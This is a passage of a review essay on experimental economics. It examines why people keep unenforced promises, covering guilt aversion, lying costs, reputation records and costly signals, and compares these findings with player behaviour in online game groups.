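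The results on money are less consistent. Nine people who wrote messages like "let's maximize OUR bonuses" shared much less often than expected, without losing any trust. Their messages resemble the promises about money that Chen and Houser's readers wrongly believed. But twelve people who wrote messages like "Trying to make the most for both of us" shared more often than expected. Since the two phrases mean almost the same thing, at least one of these results is probably due to chance.

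One small cluster of ten messages contained little more than "hello..let's play", which is close to how newcomers greet others in online games. Receivers trusted these messages about 15 points less than other messages that contained neither a promise nor a request, but their senders were no less likely to share. A simple greeting may look lazy or evasive when everyone else is making a case for being trusted, but it could make a good impression in a group where most newcomers say nothing.

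A few senders announced that they would take everything and tended to do it, which illustrates that honesty and cooperativeness are different traits. Bradley suggests that these senders disliked lying more than being unfair.

### What people learn from small talk

Most of the successful predictions above relied on a promise. When people don't know what game they will play, they can't promise to cooperate in it, so listeners have to judge their character from whatever else they say. In the experiment by Cashman and colleagues, three minutes of this kind of talk increased trust but did not help investors pick trustworthy partners.

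Bose and Sgroi (2022), in *The role of personality beliefs and “small talk” in strategic behaviour*, studied what people do learn about each other from a short chat. Students filled in a personality questionnaire. Some then chatted with a partner by text for four minutes, without knowing what would follow, while others did an unrelated task. Next, everyone guessed their partner's questionnaire answers and was paid for accuracy, and the pairs played two games.

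In the game that measured cooperation, each player had 20 pounds of experimental money and could put any amount into a joint project. Each pound contributed paid both players 75 pence, so the contributor lost 25 pence and the partner gained 75. A selfish player would contribute nothing, but the pair earned the most if both contributed everything.

After the chat, extraversion, roughly how sociable and outgoing a person is, was the only one of the five personality traits that people could judge reasonably well. They could not accurately judge agreeableness, which seems much more relevant to choosing a cooperative partner. They based their judgments mainly on how much their partner wrote, and extraverts tended to overestimate how extraverted their partners were.

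People who had chatted contributed more when they thought their partner was extraverted. According to Bose and Sgroi, people who talked more seemed more extraverted and kind, and therefore received more cooperation. Similarly, players of Girl Friend BETA who sent more messages received more help. But how much people contributed depended less on their own extraversion than on how extraverted their partner seemed. Talkative people may therefore have received more cooperation than their own behaviour would justify.

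In Girl Friend BETA, players who sent more messages cooperated more, so a group that favoured them would have been right on average. But someone who judges by the amount of talk is easier to fool than someone who waits for an explicit promise, because a defector can easily type a few more friendly lines.

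## Experiments on why people keep promises that nothing enforces

People who make a promise usually cooperate more than people who don't, even though a promise is as easy to type as a friendly line. To test several explanations for this, researchers have changed one possible reason for honesty at a time and checked whether people still kept their word.

### Promises made by someone else

People might keep promises because they dislike lying, or because of guilt aversion, a reluctance to disappoint another person's expectations. The two are hard to separate, because a promise that binds the sender also raises the receiver's expectations. Charness and Dufwenberg favoured guilt aversion, but their results fit either explanation.

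*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested whether people keep promises because they gave their word or because they don't want to disappoint someone who expects them to cooperate. In Jena, 192 students exchanged short messages in pairs, and one member of each pair was then randomly chosen as the decider. The decider could keep €14, or take €10 and roll a die for the other's benefit, the same choice player B faced in dollars in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game. Before deciding, half of the deciders were switched to a new partner and could read that partner's earlier messages. The partners never learned whether a switch had happened, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to expect cooperation either way.

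If only guilt aversion matters, deciders should honour a promise somebody else made to their new partner as readily as one of their own. If only the lying cost matters, they should feel bound only to the person they promised. The table shows how often deciders cooperated.

| | Same partner | New partner who had received a promise | New partner who had received none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider had promised** | 73% of 309 | 54% of 238 | 52% of 56 |
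| **Decider had not promised** | 52% of 75 | 54% of 56 | 56% of 34 |

Promisers cooperated 73% of the time with their original partner but 54% of the time after being switched to a new one, and this drop appeared in all six sessions. Yet they thought that a new partner who had received a promise from someone else expected nearly as much of them as the original partner did. Whether the new partner had received such a promise made almost no difference to how often they cooperated. These results contradict the simple form of guilt aversion.

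The table also shows that 54% of promisers cooperated after a switch, the same share as among people who had made no promise. In Jena, then, a promise predicted how someone would treat the person who received it, but not how they would treat anyone else. Ismayilov and Potters found instead that people who wrote promises cooperated more even when the message never arrived. Both experiments included few people who made no promise, so the disagreement may be due to chance.

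### Changing what the receiver expects

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, did the reverse, changing what recipients could expect while keeping the promise and the partner the same. The decider wrote a message, and the recipient chose whether to continue. Both then learned which of two random devices would determine whether the decider was able to cooperate. The chance was 5 in 6 with the "reliable" device and 1 in 6 with the "unreliable" one. Only the decider learned the result immediately. A decider who was able to cooperate could therefore face a recipient with high or very low expectations.

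Full cooperation cost the decider $4 and gave the recipient $12, and the decider could also cooperate by a quarter, a half or three quarters. A recipient who fully believed a promise to cooperate would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. Suppose a decider feels guilt worth 60 cents for every dollar the recipient gets below that expectation. With the reliable device, each of the first three quarters costs her $1 and reduces her guilt by $1.80. The last quarter would also cost $1 but reduce her guilt by only 60 cents, because the recipient expects only $1 more, so she stops at three quarters. With the unreliable device, she stops at one quarter, which already gives the recipient more than the expected $2. A decider who cared only about keeping her word would cooperate by the same amount with either device.

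Deciders gave more with the reliable device, mainly if they had made a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that slightly less than half of their participants felt no guilt of this kind, while the rest varied widely in how much they felt. However, each decider chose what to do under both devices before learning which one applied, and seeing the two questions together may have suggested that the answers should differ.

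Ederer and Stremitzer's deciders had raised the expectations themselves, whereas Vanberg's switched deciders faced expectations that someone else had raised. This difference could explain why the two results seem to conflict. Both results make sense if people mind disappointing someone mainly when their own promise created the expectation, which Ederer and Stremitzer call conditional guilt aversion. They also make sense if people dislike lying and feel some guilt as well. Neither experiment varied both the promise and the expectations, so together they can't show how much each motive contributes. *Self-Conscious or Fear of Hurting Another's Feeling?*, which compares a "self-promise" with a "public promise", reports strong evidence that people follow an internalised norm of keeping promises.

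*Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* reports that, in three studies with 4,453 participants, between 61% and 98% of people who promised to pay back part of a sum did so, although nobody could make them. Most still paid when there were extra precautions meant to reduce worry about their reputation, which suggests that this worry was not their only motive. Changing the size of the stakes made little difference. Most people cited obligations and norms to explain their choice.

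Other participants underestimated by up to 40% how many people would keep their promises. People keep promises often enough to make them safe to rely on, but if everybody makes them, nobody can use them to pick out the few who will break them.

### A message or a record

People who can see what a player did last time may not need promises. Bracht and Feltovich (2009), in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, compared promises with information about past behavior in a trust game with 240 people, mostly students in London and Exeter. An investor could keep 2 points or pass them to an allocator, who then either split the proceeds, giving each player 4, or kept all 8. Investing therefore earned more on average than keeping the points only if the allocator had more than a 50% chance of splitting.

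After five ordinary rounds, some investors received a message before each decision, in which the allocator could announce "Split" or "Keep". Others saw what the allocator had done the last time somebody invested, and some got both. Partners changed every round.

| What investors learned | Investors who invested | Allocators who split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 41% |
| A message | 41% | 40% |
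| The allocator's last act | 63% | 82% |
| Both | 71% | 88% |

Allocators split twice as often when investors could see their previous choice, while a message alone did not change how often they split. Cooperation was a few percentage points higher with both a message and the record than with the record alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Investors responded slightly to "Split" messages in the early rounds, but this response faded as they gained experience. By contrast, 83% invested after seeing that the allocator had split last time, and 18% invested after seeing that the allocator had kept everything.

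In the last round, when no later investor would see what allocators did, splitting fell to roughly the level in the sessions without a record. This is what we would expect if allocators had been splitting to protect their reputations. A good record is thus partly evidence of good character and partly evidence that the player expects to be watched again, and it is much less informative when the player is about to leave.

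The message may have failed partly because of its form, since free conversation usually has a larger effect than a choice between two words. Bracht and Feltovich also did not include an analysis of whether allocators who announced "Split" were more likely to split. Their experiment shows that these messages did little to raise trust or cooperation, but they may still have been somewhat informative.

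### Charging for a promise

The theory of costly signals predicts that a promise works better if making it costs something. Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021), in *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, tested this with 200 people in Düsseldorf. Each round, the computer randomly gave each player one of two sets of payoffs, which the partner could not see. Every player got 20 points if both defected, 24 for defecting on a cooperator and 10 for cooperating with a defector. If both cooperated, a player with "stag hunt" payoffs got 50 and one with "dilemma" payoffs got 22. A player with stag hunt payoffs therefore earns more by cooperating if the partner cooperates, while one with dilemma payoffs always earns more by defecting.

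In some sessions, players could send the promise "I will play H" (the label for cooperating) for free. In others, sending it cost 3 points, and in the rest they couldn't send it at all. The two middle rows are calculated from the first two using Bayes' rule.

| | Free promise | Promise costing 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Players with stag hunt payoffs who promised | 82% | 49% |
| Players with dilemma payoffs who promised | 43% | 4% |
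| Chance that a promiser had stag hunt payoffs | 66% | 92% |
| Chance that a silent player had stag hunt payoffs | 24% | 35% |
| Pairs with stag hunt payoffs who both cooperated | 81% | 63% |
| Average points for players with stag hunt payoffs | 30.8 | 26.8 |

The fee made promises more reliable, but it deterred about half of the people who had an honest promise to make. Players with stag hunt payoffs therefore earned more when promises were free. Without any promises, they averaged 21.7. Under the standard theory, selfish players could average at most 30 with free promises and 32 with the fee. The actual average was above 30 when promises were free and below 32 when they carried the fee.

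Free promises worked because 57% of the players with dilemma payoffs didn't make them, even though a false promise could only have helped those players. Kirchsteiger and colleagues conclude that about half of people won't make a promise they intend to break. This behaviour is easier to explain in their game than in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, where a B who hates lying does better by promising and cooperating than by saying nothing. In Kirchsteiger and colleagues' game, a player with dilemma payoffs who made a promise and kept it would earn at most 22 and might earn 10, while one who stayed silent and defected would earn at least 20.

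A model in which half of all players keep every promise predicts averages of 31.25 and 27, close to the observed averages, but Kirchsteiger and colleagues chose that proportion after seeing how many players stayed silent. Players also had little reason to lie, since a player with dilemma payoffs gained only 4 points, or 16 cents, by persuading a partner to cooperate. Some may have stayed silent because they thought the gain was too small to bother sending a message.

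Small costs put people off sending messages even when nobody has much reason to lie. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) describes a stag hunt in which 250 people played 40 rounds with changing partners. Before playing, they could announce that they would hunt the stag, the riskier choice. If both players hunted the stag, each earned 200 points more than if both played safe.

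| Price of a message | Announced the stag | Hunted the stag |
|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% |
| 10 points | 24% | 83% |
| 100 points | 11% | 76% |
| 300 points | 5% | 28% |

Sending a message cost 10 points, worth less than half a cent at the experiment's exchange rate. That was enough to stop most people from sending one, but they still chose to hunt the stag. Blume and colleagues explain this by what players can infer from silence. A player who expected the worse outcome could have paid 10 points to announce the stag and hoped to gain 200, so a player who stays silent presumably expects the stag already. When a message costs 300 points, nobody would sensibly send one, so players can infer nothing from silence and most play safe.

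Silence is therefore harder to interpret than in the greeting example, where silent strangers were less likely to cooperate. Silent players in the Düsseldorf game were also more likely to defect, but most silent players in the stag hunt were cooperators who saw no need to pay.

### The effort of writing

Writing also takes effort, and receivers may give senders credit for that effort. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, tested this with 204 people on a site for paid online tasks. Senders could promise to share the money by sending the ready-made message "I will choose Left", but only after moving between 0 and 20 sliders to specified positions. Moving 20 sliders took about a minute.

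Receivers were more likely to trust a promise if it had required more sliders. Among promises that required at least one, each extra slider went with about 0.6 points more trust, or roughly 12 points between 1 slider and 20. But senders weren't detectably more likely to keep promises that had taken more effort, and when Bradley asked receivers directly, they didn't expect senders to be. Receivers may have wanted to reward the effort. In a second experiment with 103 people, neither extra effort nor the promise itself clearly raised trust, so the effect of effort may not be real. Bradley suspects that participants were confused by a new rule under which chance sometimes replaced the sender's decision.

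This is a weak test of costly signalling because the senders hardly minded the effort. At least half said they would pay nothing to skip the sliders. Still, the handwritten notes that Chen and Houser collected also suggest that effort is poor evidence of honesty. Broken promises averaged 18 words and kept ones 13, though the difference might be due to chance. Readers trusted the longer promises more.

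### Paying to join a group of cooperators

A group can also charge for membership and hope that only cooperators will pay. In *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022) recruited 372 Czech students. They used the students' choices in an earlier game to sort them into cooperators, selfish players and "tempted" players, who cooperated until the gain from defecting became large. About a week later, the students played five rounds in groups of four. Each round, every member received 40 crowns and could put any part of it into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally among the group.

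Before playing, students chose between a free group and one whose members paid part of their money each round as a fee to show that they meant to contribute. The experimenters destroyed the fee, so nobody gained from it. Some students, chosen at random, faced a fee of 15% and others 2.5%. The instructions for both groups said that members should contribute as much as possible.

If fees sort people, selfish players should be less willing to pay them. With a 15% fee, 57% of cooperators, 46% of tempted players and 32% of selfish players chose the group that charged it. With a 2.5% fee, the figures were 67%, 70% and 61%. The higher fee sorted people better, though the difference between the two conditions is too imprecise for us to be sure. Selfish students facing the higher fee were also about twice as likely as cooperators to call the fee wasteful when explaining their choice.

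The estimates below are for the 284 students who went on to play. The earnings are calculated from the fitted model.

| | Paid 15% | Refused to pay 15% | Paid 2.5% | Refused to pay 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of contributing nothing in a round | 6% | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| Chance of contributing everything left | 34% | 13% | 26% | 8% |
| Total earnings in crowns | 286 | 287 | 313 | 284 |

Members who paid 15% contributed the largest share of what they had left, but the fee left them earning no more than those who refused to pay it. Members who paid 2.5% earned the most. The high fee also kept out many cooperators, who might have made good members.

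The low fee may not have worked by sorting people. Cooperators were 46% of the students. If both conditions had the same mix, cooperators made up about 55% of those who chose the 15% group, but only 46% of those who chose the 2.5% group. Even so, members who had paid 2.5% contributed more than those who had refused. Perhaps the payment made them expect more of each other, or their choice of group was a better sign of what they meant to do in this game than their earlier choices were. Lang and colleagues suggest that high fees might be worthwhile where a single free-rider could ruin the whole effort, as in combat or a dangerous hunt.

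### What honest senders pay and what liars pay

All these fees are the same for honest and dishonest senders. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, varied the costs of honesty and lying separately. In Budapest, 196 students played a game in which a sender, whose high or low quality was hidden from the receiver, chose one of two meaningless symbols. Both kinds of sender wanted a 1,200-forint prize, but the receiver gained only by giving it to a high-quality sender and refusing it to a low-quality one.

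Depending on the condition, an honest high-quality sender paid 100 forints to use the "high" symbol, used it for free, or received 100 forints for using it. The researchers separately varied the difference in cost between the high and low symbols. The table shows how often senders used the symbol that matched their quality and how often receivers made the right decision.

| | Honest signals | Right decisions |
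|---|---|---|
| **Honest senders receive 100** | 59% | 55% |
| **Honest senders pay nothing** | 57% | 53% |
| **Honest senders pay 100** | 60% | 52% |
| **Both symbols cost the same** | 49% | 48% |
| **High symbol costs everyone 1,500 more** | 56% | 52% |
| **High symbol costs low-quality senders 1,500 more and high-quality senders 200 more** | 71% | 58% |

Honesty did not collapse when honest senders were paid, as it should have if honest signals had to be costly. It rose when the high symbol cost low-quality senders more than the prize was worth but high-quality senders could still afford it. This agrees with the formal models in which the trade-off facing a liar keeps signals honest. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the honest sender's payment varied by only 200 forints and the liar's extra cost by 1,500. Honesty was also far from complete. Near the end, over 90% of low-quality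 senders used the low symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used the high one.

The symbols had no meaning outside the game, so using the "wrong" one broke no promise. When both symbols cost the same to send, senders were honest no more often than chance would predict. In Düsseldorf, where the free message was a sentence that could turn out to be false, many players who had a reason to lie did not. People may be reluctant to lie in ordinary language in a way that they are not with arbitrary symbols.

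### Which of these could work in a game group

Members of an online game group meet repeatedly, see what others do, and can leave or be expelled. Takano and colleagues measured some of the behaviour these features might produce in the game Girl Friend BETA, but not whether that behaviour kept messages honest.

| Feature of the group | What the logs measured | What they only suggest |
|---|---|---|
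| Players meet again | Players cooperated more with those who had cooperated with them | The prospect of meeting again keeps greetings honest |
| Players see each other's acts | Past cooperation went with much more help than direct messages did | Players help because others are watching |
| Groups can expel members | Nothing about expulsion as a punishment for deceit | Fear of expulsion deters false friendliness |
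| Players can leave | Many players changed groups, and cooperators left more often than others | Liars leave before anyone can punish them |

The logs are most consistent with Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, in which investors relied on the record and mostly ignored the announcement. But nobody randomly assigned which players' acts the group could see, so we can't conclude from the logs that visibility made players more helpful.

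A lying cost and conditional guilt aversion can affect behavior only if the sender has made a promise, or at least created an expectation, and most messages in the game were probably just friendly. In the Jena experiment, deciders who had chatted with their partner without promising anything cooperated no more with that partner than with a new one. There were only 75 such cases, but they give little reason to think that a friendly message alone commits the sender to cooperating.

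Liars would face a trade-off only if members treated a friendly player who doesn't help worse than a silent one who doesn't help. There is no sign of this in the logs. Among players who cooperated equally often, those who sent more messages received slightly more help. However, the regression estimated a single effect of messages for all players, whether or not they cooperated, so it could have missed a penalty that fell only on friendly defectors. It also covered just 48 hours, and members may take longer to resent someone.

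The Diplomacy studies did not test whether players known to have lied found fewer allies in their next game. We also can't tell from the published figures for ARC Raiders whether matching players by behaviour keeps them honest when they talk to each other.

The company behind Girl Friend BETA could test the effect of reputation with records it already has. A player's last day before changing groups resembles the final round of Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, because the old group will have little chance to respond. If reputation keeps players helpful, they should stop finishing off enemies for the group that day, and any friendly messages they still send should no longer predict help.
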